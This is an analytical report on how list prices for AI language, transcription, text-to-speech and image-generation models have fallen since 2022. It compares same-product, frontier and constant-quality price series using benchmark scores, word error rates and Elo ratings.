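# Price declines for AI speech, image and video generation

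## How the prices are measured, and the language-model trend

AI companies sell speech, image and video models to software developers in much the same way as they sell language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots. A developer's program sends a request through the provider's programming interface (API), the model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider charges for the input, the output, or both. Many of these prices have fallen since 2022, some very fast. The measured rate of decline depends on what is held constant when comparing prices.

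The unit of sale differs by medium. Providers usually charge for transcription by the minute of audio. They charge for synthetic speech by the character of text read aloud or by the minute of speech produced, for images by the piece, and for video by the second. They charge for language models by the token, a piece of a word, and now bill many other models by the token too, counting small pieces of an image, a sound or a video. In OpenAI's price list of November 2026, live transcription costs $0.017 a minute, while pictures from its newest image models cost $30 per million tokens. Converting a price per token to a price per picture requires knowing how many tokens a picture takes.

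All of these are list prices, the public pay-as-you-go rates before discounts. A list price can include a profit margin or be set below the provider's computing costs, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Customers also don't always pay the list price. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the company Ramp in which the effective price that firms pay per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. Some of that drop may come from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from any model getting cheaper.

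### Three price series

A same-product price is the list price of one named model followed over time. For example, the research group Epoch AI records that GPT-3, an early large language model, cost $60 per million tokens when OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2021 and $20 from September 2022. Such prices mostly change little. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that language models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. One exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, which was priced at $1 per million input tokens when it was announced on June 26, 2026 and $0.20 from July 30 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

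The frontier price is the list price of the best model on sale at a given date. Because the best model keeps changing, buyers can get far more for their money even when the frontier price stays flat.

The constant-quality price is the lowest list price, at a given date, of any model at least as good as a fixed reference model. Here the product changes too, but the standard it has to meet does not. Take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and its score of 86 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Epoch AI's data, these models in turn became the cheapest to match or beat that score:

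| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| May 23, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| February 5, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

(The prices blend three parts input with one part output, since providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.)

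To compare falls over different spans, one can convert each to an annual factor, the number of times cheaper something gets per year:

annual factor = (old price ÷ new price)^(1 ÷ years elapsed)

The price fell 208-fold in 1.9 years from the first row of the table to the last, which is about 17-fold a year (208^(1/1.9)). This calculation is misleading over short periods. Luna's one price cut, fivefold in 34 days, would come out as a decline of more than 30-million-fold a year.

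### LLMflation

The best-known claim about constant-quality prices comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024) by Guido Appenzeller of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller used old prices from the Internet Archive to find the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. The search covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, plus Meta's Llama models as sold by outside hosts. Where input and output prices differed, Appenzeller took their simple average. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B did so for $0.06, which means the price fell by a factor of 1,000, or a factor of 10 a year.

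For the stricter threshold score of 83, the record starts only in March 2023, with GPT-4. By November 2024 the price at that level had fallen 62-fold, or about 12-fold a year. Both rates are close to the tenfold yearly trend, but two thresholds on one test are weak evidence for a general law.

Appenzeller gives six causes for the price decline. First, chips do more work per dollar. Second, models run at lower numerical precision. Developers at first stored each number in 16 bits, and he expected 4 bits to become common, for at least a fourfold gain. Third, better software needs less computation and, just as importantly, moves less data in and out of memory. Fourth, models have shrunk. By late 2024, a model with one billion parameters outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, largely because developers trained the small models on far more text. Fifth, tuning after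 the main training run has improved, for instance through human feedback. Sixth, some models have open weights, meaning that a company publishes the parameters for download. Any host can then sell access to the model, and competition reduces profit margins.

Five of these lower the cost of running a model, while the sixth mainly reduces profit. None is specific to text, so there is some reason to expect similar price declines in other media. Appenzeller mentions in passing, without figures, that text-to-speech models are "equally cheap". He thought the decline might slow, and precision in particular can be lowered only so far.

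### Other estimates

Epoch AI did a broader version of this analysis in 2025, using six benchmarks (standard tests for models) instead of one. It set a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier scores on a benchmark. For each threshold, it collected the successive cheapest models, as in the table above, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the threshold, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest declines all began after January 2024, and some are based on as few as four models, so the 900 figure deserves little weight. The wide range matters more, because it shows that there is no single price trend for a model of fixed ability; the rate depends on which ability is chosen.

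Price per token also does not reflect how many tokens a model uses, so a model that charges half as much per token but writes four times as many costs more to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any host charged at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the central estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the confidence interval includes the possibility of no decline. The paper summarises the overall decline as a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

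That is well below Epoch AI's median. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to three differences in method. They counted tokens, started later and so missed the first rush of price cuts, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They too found that the rate of decline depends on the performance level. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7 a year for the lowest.

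They also tried to separate the effect of better technology from that of changing profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell more slowly, by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute roughly a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. Shrinking margins may therefore explain a good part of the overall decline on the mathematics test.

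The newest estimate of this kind is close to Appenzeller's. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, when the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, the factor is 4.7. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes.

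Zhu's figures are much lower. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use, relating the list prices of all models on sale to an ability score drawn from many benchmarks. At constant ability, prices per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, an annual factor of only 1.7. Almost all of the decline came in months when new models were released, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The lowest prices should fall faster than a market-wide average, but in Zhu's data the lowest price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 2.3 among models above the top quartile.

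Zhu's figure differs from Roodman and Bye's partly because Zhu's series counts price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. The age of the standard probably also contributes, since a middling score in January 2025 was already dated. Tenfold a year is therefore a fair round figure for the fall in the lowest price of reaching a recently impressive test score, but a poor guide to the price of the average token on sale.

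### Objections

All of these series rely on test scores, which a developer can raise by training on the test, deliberately or by accident. Appenzeller and Epoch AI both acknowledge this. Zhu tried to measure the effect and found signs consistent with contamination in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models but changed the gaps between them on the ability scale. A given increase in ability then corresponded to a smaller difference in price, so the index assigned less value to newer models' gains. As a result, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 40% to 29% with Zhu's main method and from 59% to 32% with another. The 29% figure is not clearly different from zero.

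Human votes offer a partial check on whether test leakage explains the falling prices. Epoch AI's six benchmarks include Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes produce an Elo rating. Image models are rated the same way. The price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's original rating fell more than 500-fold, from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. Test leakage cannot account for a drop of that size, because Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise. However, voters can reward a pleasing style over a correct answer, so the result does not settle how much real ability got cheaper.

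A second worry is that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can use enough tokens to cancel a lower price per token. Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 estimate for that reason. For the models it included, it checked the cost of full test runs and found similar declines; in the worst case, the cost fell by a factor of 200 a year while the token price fell by a factor of 400. Later models also use fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two runs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% right, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, but the cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

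I don't think the matter is settled. According to the same article, small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell. Zhu's test was weak, though, because it applied mid-2026 token counts to earlier months.

The best models have hardly become cheaper. Appenzeller noted that o1, OpenAI's leading model in November 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. LLMflation is the decline in price at constant quality, so a customer who always buys the best model sees little of it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found the same split across the market. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years and those of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend.

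In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. Appenzeller's measure, a simple average of the input and output prices, gives $24 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $60 for GPT-3 five years before, so the price fell by a factor of 1.2 a year. Even that small fall overstates how much cheaper the best models have become to use, because they now write much more per task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model through a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

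## Transcription and synthetic speech

Google charged $0.024 to transcribe a minute of audio in 2022, and in August 2023 it announced a cut from that rate to $0.016 (Barnes and Ioannou, 2023, *Cloud Speech-to-Text V2 API and Chirp are now Generally Available*). Amazon probably charged the same in 2022, because its June 2020 price of $0.06 for a two-and-a-half-minute clip also works out to $0.024 a minute (AWS, *Amazon Transcribe pricing*).

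Some early savings came from changes to billing rules rather than lower rates. Until November 2022, Google rounded every request up to the next 15 seconds, so a five-second voice command cost as much as a fifteen-second one. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text release notes* record the switch to one-second increments, which cut the cost of that command by two thirds even though the price per minute stayed the same. Amazon still has a 15-second minimum.

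The larger change came from OpenAI, which released Whisper, a speech recognition model with open weights, in September 2022. In March 2023 it began selling access to the large-v2 version for $0.006 a minute (OpenAI, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*). That was a quarter of Google's price at the time. Six months later Microsoft cut its rate for recorded files from $1.00 to $0.36 an hour, which is also $0.006 a minute (HeikoRa, 2023, *Updates to Azure AI Speech Service pricing*). Amazon now charges the same for recorded files (AWS, *Amazon Transcribe Pricing*). Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Whisper, but it seems unlikely that the prices match by coincidence.

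Google's transcription prices have fallen only for customers who moved to the new version of its service. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* for 2026 lists the old version at $0.024 a minute, the same rate as in 2022. The new version costs $0.016 a minute, falling to $0.004 for usage beyond two million minutes a month. Customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for a transcript pay $0.003 a minute.

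### OpenAI's prices since Whisper

OpenAI has never changed the price of its original Whisper service. It has added other models around it:

| Model | On sale from | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| whisper-1 (Whisper large-v2) | March 2023 | $0.006 |
| gpt-4o-transcribe | March 2025 | $0.006 |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | March 2025 | $0.003 |
| gpt-transcribe | 2026 | $0.0045 |
| gpt-live-transcribe (live audio) | 2026 | $0.017 |

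Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents* lists the 2025 prices, which were the same in September 2026. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that gpt-transcribe costs 25% less than gpt-4o-transcribe and has an error rate 0.7 percentage points lower.

OpenAI will shut down whisper-1 and both gpt-4o transcription models on February 26, 2027. For recorded files, it recommends gpt-transcribe, which costs 25% less than whisper-1 but 50% more than the mini model. gpt-transcribe is more accurate than the mini model, though some customers may not need the extra accuracy.

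Live transcription costs almost four times as much as gpt-transcribe. Amazon's gap is smaller, at $0.01 for live speech and $0.006 for recordings. A provider can hold a recorded file until it has computers free, but it must process live speech immediately. Barnes and Ioannou give a similar explanation for Google's discount to customers willing to wait, which is that their work runs on otherwise idle capacity.

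### The price of Whisper's accuracy

To find a constant-quality price for transcription, one needs a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

*Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices, gives an example of how word error rate (WER) is calculated. A model that transcribes "the cat sat on the mat" as "cat is on the big mat" has dropped one word, changed one and added one. That is three errors in six words, or a WER of 50%.

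Before counting errors, Artificial Analysis removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as "25" for "twenty-five", and deletes filler words like "um". It tests models on about eight hours of English speech. Half the weight goes to a private set of recordings typical of what people say to voice assistants. The other half is split between speeches in the European Parliament and company earnings calls. Developers can't train on the private half, so test leakage is less of a worry than with most language-model benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also runs old and new models through the same test, so a 2023 model can be compared with one from 2026. Its error rates from before February 2026 can't be compared with later ones, because that month it replaced one set of recordings and corrected the reference transcripts of two others.

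In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 a WER of 4.1% and a price of $6.00 per 1,000 minutes, the same as at launch. The cheapest model at least as accurate was Voxtral Mini, an open-weights model from the French company Mistral, which the hosting company DeepInfra sold for $1.00. The constant-quality price therefore fell sixfold in 3.7 years, an annual factor of about 1.6. A slightly looser standard gives a faster decline:

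| Highest WER accepted | Cheapest paid model | Price per 1,000 minutes | Annual factor since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | Voxtral Mini (3.8%) | $1.00 | 1.6 |
| 4.2% | Modulate STT Batch English VFast (4.2%) | $0.42 | 2.0 |
| 4.7% | StepAudio 2.5 ASR (4.7%) | $0.37 | 2.1 |

The price in the second row is less than half that in the first, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in accuracy. Whisper large-v2 has an error rate of 4.06%, and Modulate's model 4.23%. Appenzeller estimates that people speak around 10,000 words an hour, so the difference is 17 more errors per hour of speech, on top of about 400.

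The test is not precise enough to separate Whisper from Modulate, whose scores differ by 0.17 points, because how a host runs a model can change its score by far more than that. In a slightly later version of the table, in Artificial Analysis' *Whisper*, the same Whisper large-v3 weights score 4.07% on fal.ai, 4.49% on Groq and 10.06% on Replicate. An estimate that prices fall by a factor of 2 a year is therefore as defensible as an estimate of 1.6.

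The decline is slightly faster when measured from the 2022 cloud price. Google then charged $24 per 1,000 minutes, while StepAudio 2.5 ASR costs $0.37. Nobody has run Google's 2022 models through the current test, but if we generously assume that StepAudio is as good, the price has fallen 65-fold in four years, or 2.8-fold a year.

Some prices in the table are estimates because certain hosts charge for computing time, which Artificial Analysis converts into a price per minute of audio by timing a sample. This probably explains why the figure for Whisper large-v3 on fal.ai rose from $1.15 to $6.78 between the two versions of the table. The prices of Voxtral Mini and Modulate's model did not change.

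### Better transcripts for less money

The constant-quality price does not fully reflect buyers' gains in accuracy. MAI-Transcribe-2, which Microsoft released on September 3, 2026, has a word error rate of 2.0%, half that of Whisper large-v2. It costs $1.67 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.10 an hour, which is 72% less than Whisper.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) states that this price is a limited-time offer until the end of the year. The model's predecessor, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, costs $6.00. The new model is also about four times as fast, so lower running costs may explain part of the discount. Microsoft's claim to the best price on the market is wrong if it means the lowest, since more than a dozen entries in the November table cost less.

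Other companies offer similar gains. Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, from SpaceXAI, has a WER of 2.3% at the same $1.67, and a preview model from China Telecom matches Microsoft's 2.0% for $1.51. Even the most accurate model in the table, an Alibaba preview with a WER of 1.7%, costs $2.82, which is less than an adequate model cost in 2023 and less than half of what OpenAI charges for Whisper.

### Why other hosts could undercut OpenAI

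Whisper's weights are open, so many hosts besides OpenAI can sell the same model. In the later table, Groq, which designs its own chips, sells Whisper large-v3 for $1.85 per 1,000 minutes and the faster large-v3-turbo for $0.67. The turbo price is a ninth of what OpenAI charges for large-v2, although turbo's word error rate is slightly worse, at 4.6%.

Turbo is cheaper because OpenAI cut Whisper's decoder, the part of the model that writes the text, from 32 layers to 4. The decoder runs once for every token, so shrinking it removes most of the repeated work. OpenAI left the encoder, which processes up to 30 seconds of sound in a single pass, unchanged.

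Hosts can save more by batching, or processing many pieces of audio together, because the chip then fetches the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group. Long recordings suit batching well because a host can split them and transcribe the pieces together.

The measured speeds fit this account. OpenAI's Whisper service transcribes at 33 times the speed of the audio, while Groq runs large-v3 at 311 times and turbo at 422 times. But these figures measure how soon the customer gets a transcript, including network delay, so they are only a loose guide to cost. Replicate's version of large-v2 runs at only 2.3 times the speed of the audio, yet it costs $2.66, less than half of OpenAI's price. Open competition also doesn't lower every seller's price, as the telecoms company Telnyx lists turbo at $15.00.

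Prices could fall a good deal further. Parakeet, a small open-weights model from Nvidia, needs 0.24 seconds of computing per minute of audio on rented Amazon hardware, which costs a fraction of a cent per hour of audio, according to AWS News' *Cost-effective multilingual audio transcription at scale with Parakeet-TDT and AWS Batch* (2026). Together AI sells the same model for $0.09 an hour, at least nine times as much. Some of the difference pays for idle machines, support and the convenience of not running the model oneself, but computing costs don't seem to be keeping the list price up.

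Transcription prices may also fall more slowly than language model prices. Much of the decline for language models came from replacing huge models with small ones, and transcription models had much less room to shrink. Whisper's large version had only about 1.5 billion parameters to begin with, and Parakeet has 0.6 billion.

### Synthetic speech

Text-to-speech models turn text into spoken audio. Comparing prices per character with prices per minute requires a conversion. At 10,000 words an hour and about six characters a word, including the space, a minute of speech uses about 1,000 characters, or 900 for a slower reader. A price of $15 per million characters is therefore about $0.015 a minute.

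For quality there is no equivalent of the word error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings instead, based on blind votes for the more natural-sounding of two readings of the same text. These are some of the models on sale around August 2026:

| Model | Released | Approximate price per minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | August 2023 | $0.10 | 1,097 |
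| OpenAI tts-1 | November 2023 | $0.015 | 1,083 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | December 2024 | $0.05 | 1,081 |
| Kokoro (open weights) | January 2025 | $0.00065 | 1,055 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | March 2025 | $0.015 | not rated |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | December 2025 | $0.015 | 1,037 |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | February 2026 | $0.10 | 1,173 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | April 2026 | $0.03 | 1,212 |
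| Speechify Simba 3.2 | July 2026 | $0.01 | 1,229 |

Price and rating are only weakly related here. Simba 3.2 has the highest rating and the second-lowest price, while Flash v2.5 costs more than three times as much as tts-1 and has a nearly identical rating. Customers may be paying for a short delay or a particular voice, which the votes don't measure.

Successive models from the same company have not become cheaper either. ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic voices, charges $100 per million characters for Eleven v3, the same as for its 2023 model. OpenAI priced gpt-4o-mini-tts at about the level of tts-1. Google doubled its price, from $10 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS to $20 for the 3.1 version. At 25 tokens per second of speech, that is $0.015 and $0.03 a minute. The newer Google voice is much better, and its lead of 175 Elo points means that listeners should prefer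 it in about 73% of comparisons.

OpenAI's remaining customers also face a price increase. The company will retire tts-1 and gpt-4o-mini-tts on January 6, 2027, and recommends gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, a model built for live conversation, as the replacement. OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens of audio from that model, compared with $12 for gpt-4o-mini-tts. If both models use the same number of tokens per minute of speech, the price of a minute will rise from 1.5 cents to about 2.5 cents.

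### The cheapest match for tts-1

The cheapest voice rated at least as high as tts-1 is Simba 3.2, at $10 per million characters. Assuming that tts-1 cost $15 at launch, as it does now, the constant-quality price fell by a third in 2.75 years, or by a factor of only 1.2 per year, although Simba is rated far higher than tts-1.

Kokoro is a small model, with 82 million parameters, and Replicate sells it for $0.65 per million characters, 23 times less than tts-1. Its rating is 28 points lower. Each rating has a margin of error of 11 points either way, and the two ranges don't overlap, so tts-1 is probably the better voice. But a 28-point gap means that listeners should prefer tts-1 only 54% of the time. If the two models are treated as equal in quality, the price fell by a factor of 3.1 per year.

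The measured rate of decline depends as much on the starting point as on the quality threshold. Google's Studio voices, from February 2023, have a rating of 1,070 and cost $160 per million characters. Nine months later, OpenAI's tts-1 offered a slightly higher rating for less than a tenth of that price. Similarly, tts-1-hd, the more expensive version of OpenAI's model, matched ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 within three months, at $30 against $100. With Simba 3.2 as the match in 2026, the price of either older voice's quality has fallen about 2.2-fold a year, with most of the drop in the first few months. OpenAI's arrival seems to have lowered prices for synthetic speech as Whisper did for transcription. Roodman and Bye found similarly steep early declines in the price of language models.

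The price of a voice rated at least 1,055 fell from $160 for Studio to $0.65 for Kokoro, a 246-fold drop in 3.5 years, or 4.8-fold a year. This is the steepest decline that the leaderboard supports, and it uses the earliest start and the lower standard. The estimate again assumes that old models launched at their 2026 list prices, and it ignores any cheap voice that left the market before Artificial Analysis could rate it.

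(Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite TTS would be a marginally cheaper match for Studio, at $9.20, but the leaderboard's conversion of Google's token prices looks unreliable. In May, according to OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026), it put Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS at $36.61 per million characters, and around August at $18.30.)

By November, Simba had lost its lead, and Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranked the new Eleven v4 first. Kokoro remained the cheapest model in the comparison, still at $0.65.

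### Was synthetic speech "equally cheap"?

Appenzeller calculated that a language model of GPT-3's class could process every word spoken by someone who talks for 10 hours a day, every day, for about $2 a year. He added that text-to-speech models are "equally cheap" and concluded that a simple voice assistant was now "essentially free" to run.

In the same example, ten hours a day comes to 36.5 million words a year, or about 219 million characters. Having tts-1 read them aloud would cost roughly $3,300, more than 1,000 times as much as the language model.

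GPT-3 was arguably an outdated standard by November 2024, so a fair comparison might allow an outdated voice too. The cheapest voice on the leaderboard from before that date is StyleTTS 2, which costs $2.82 per million characters and has a rating of only 884. Using it would still cost about $620. Kokoro, which came out two months after Appenzeller wrote, lowers the cost to around $140, or 70 times that of the language model.

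His conclusion about voice assistants is sounder than the comparison behind it, because few people talk to one for 10 hours a day. In a five-minute conversation split evenly between user and assistant, Whisper and tts-1 together cost about five cents. That is negligible for a hobbyist, but a company handling a million such calls a month would pay over $50,000 for speech alone.

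## Images

The best AI images cost far more than they did in 2022. OpenAI charged $0.02 for a picture when it opened its DALL-E 2 model to developers in November 2022. In September 2026 a picture of the same size from its best model, at the highest quality setting, cost $0.21:

| OpenAI model | Date | Price of a 1024 × 1024 image |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | November 2022 | $0.02 |
| DALL-E 3 | November 2023 | $0.04 (HD version $0.08) |
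| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | $0.011 low, $0.042 medium, $0.167 high |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | $0.009 low, $0.034 medium, $0.133 high |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | $0.006 low, $0.053 medium, $0.211 high |
| GPT Image 2.5 | September 2026 | $0.013 medium, $0.053 high, $0.211 max |

The prices for GPT Image 1 to 2 come from OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* from late September 2026 lists the DALL-E prices and the $0.211 for GPT Image 2.5. Grida's *GPT Image 2.5* gives the other two figures for that model, which come from OpenAI's cost calculator.

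Since GPT Image 1, the quality setting has affected the price more than the choice of model. A high-quality picture from GPT Image 2 costs 35 times as much as a low-quality one. A developer who needs only a rough draft can therefore pay less than in 2022. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT Image 1 estimated roughly $0.02, $0.07 and $0.19 for the three settings, somewhat more than the guide. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the lower figures in *OpenAI* at the time and still called the model "quite expensive".

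Google's prices rose steeply in 2025 and have since come most of the way back down:

| Google model | Date | 1024 × 1024 image | 4K image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Fast, Standard, Ultra) | June 2025 | $0.02, $0.04, $0.06 | – |
| Nano Banana | August 2025 | $0.039 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | $0.134 | $0.24 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | $0.067 | $0.151 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | June 2026 | $0.0336 | – |
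| Nano Banana 2.1 | by October 2026 | $0.0336 | $0.113 |

Nano Banana 2 costs half as much as Nano Banana Pro, and voters rate it slightly higher. Version 2.1 halved the price again, and Google describes it as an improvement on Nano Banana 2.

### Billing by token

Google and OpenAI now bill most of their images by the token. A Nano Banana Pro picture of up to 2048 × 2048 pixels takes 1,120 tokens, and Google charges $120 per million of them:

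1,120 × $120 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.134

A 1024 × 1024 picture from Nano Banana 2 or 2.1 also takes 1,120 tokens, but the rate is $60 per million tokens for Nano Banana 2 and $30 for 2.1. Google's price cuts therefore came entirely from lower token rates.

OpenAI's price for a high-quality square picture rose by about a quarter between GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 2, even though the price per token fell by a quarter. GPT Image 1 used 4,160 tokens for such a picture at $40 per million tokens, or about $0.166. GPT Image 2 costs $30 per million tokens, but its price of $0.211 per picture implies that it uses about 7,000 tokens.

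The names of quality settings can also be misleading. In GPT Image 2.5, "high" uses 1,756 tokens and costs the same as "medium" did in GPT Image 2, while the new "max" setting costs the same as the old "high". A customer who keeps asking for "high" now pays a quarter as much. It is unclear whether the picture is as good, because Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2.5 only at "max".

Segmind's *GPT Image 2.5 API* reports that the reseller's customers paid an average of $0.096 per image with GPT Image 2, and $0.028 or $0.037 with the two versions of GPT Image 2.5. Segmind charges 25% more per token than OpenAI. It collected the GPT Image 2.5 figures within hours of the launch and warns against relying on them.

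By November OpenAI was selling GPT Image 2.6 at the same token rate. If it uses as many tokens as its predecessor, the highest-quality image still costs about $0.21.

### What the higher price buys

Part of the extra money pays for larger images. A 4K image from Nano Banana Pro has up to 4096 × 4096 pixels, 16 times as many as a 1024 × 1024 image, and costs 1.8 times as much. That comes to 1.4 cents per million pixels, compared with 1.9 cents for DALL-E 2 and 0.7 cents for Nano Banana 2.1. Per pixel, large images have become cheaper since 2022, but this doesn't help buyers who need only small ones.

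Buyers also get image editing and legible text. DALL-E 3 accepted only text as input, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3*, so developers couldn't give it a photograph to edit. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* shows the newest models recolouring one vase in a kitchen photograph, changing a person's clothes, and translating a diagram's labels into Spanish. They can also produce transparent backgrounds, short looping animations, and logos that stay sharp at any size. These are selected examples, and the developer guide for GPT Image 2.5 still warned that the model could misplace text.

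Such features can save a designer substantial work, but they make it hard to compare the 2022 and 2026 prices directly because the products differ.

### Ratings from blind votes

Artificial Analysis rates image models by blind votes, as it does synthetic voices, with voters choosing between two pictures made from the same prompt. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts how often voters will prefer model A to model B:

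share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model should win 50% of votes against a model with an equal rating, and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. In the September 2026 leaderboard, DALL-E 2 has 542 points, DALL-E 3 has 776, and the best version of GPT Image 2.5 has 1,195. Voters should therefore prefer DALL-E 3 to DALL-E 2 about 79% of the time, and GPT Image 2.5 to DALL-E 3 about 92% of the time.

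A rating is meaningful only relative to others in the same snapshot. Midjourney v6 led with 1,176 points in 2024, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, but had 874 in September 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, GPT Image 2 at its high setting fell from 1,339 points to 1,171 in only three months, from June to September 2026.

Subtracting a constant from the older ratings wouldn't fix this, because the gaps between models also changed. GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 were tied in June and 85 points apart in September. A change of voters may be one reason. Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons* explains that the ratings now combine votes from a recruited panel with public votes cast before January 1, 2026.

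The votes also leave out much of what buyers pay for, such as photo editing, because they compare single pictures made from a text prompt.

### The price of DALL-E 3's quality

Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard includes both DALL-E 3 and current models, which allows a fair comparison of prices at constant quality. DALL-E 3 cost $40 per 1,000 images in November 2023. The cheapest model rated at least as high is Infinity 8B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company ByteDance, which costs $1.70 per 1,000 images. The price fell 24-fold in 2.9 years, or by a factor of 3.0 per year.

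Artificial Analysis may have calculated the $1.70 price from a charge for computing time, as it does for some transcription models. The next cheapest models that match DALL-E 3 cost $3.00, which implies that prices fell by a factor of 2.5 per year. One of them, P-Image-Ideogram at its lowest setting, leads DALL-E 3 by 140 points, so a lenient quality standard does not explain the lower price.

The same snapshot supports the calculation for other reference models:

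| Reference model (rating) | Price per 1,000 at launch | Cheapest match (rating) | Price in September 2026 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (542) | $20, November 2022 | Sana Sprint 1.6B (753) | $1.50 | 1.9 |
| DALL-E 3 (776) | $40, November 2023 | Infinity 8B (874) | $1.70 | 3.0 |
| GPT Image 1, high (1,010) | $167, April 2025 | Muse Image (1,112) | $10.00 | 7 |

The price of matching a reference model's quality has fallen faster for more recent models. Nano Banana Pro cost $134 per 1,000 images in November 2025. Ten months later, Meta's Muse Image had a slightly higher rating and cost $10. The results for GPT Image 1 and Nano Banana Pro depend heavily on Muse Image's price, and Meta could be selling below cost to attract customers. Without Muse Image, the annual decline for GPT Image 1 drops to about 5.5-fold, and the ten-month decline for Nano Banana Pro drops from 13-fold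 to about 7-fold.

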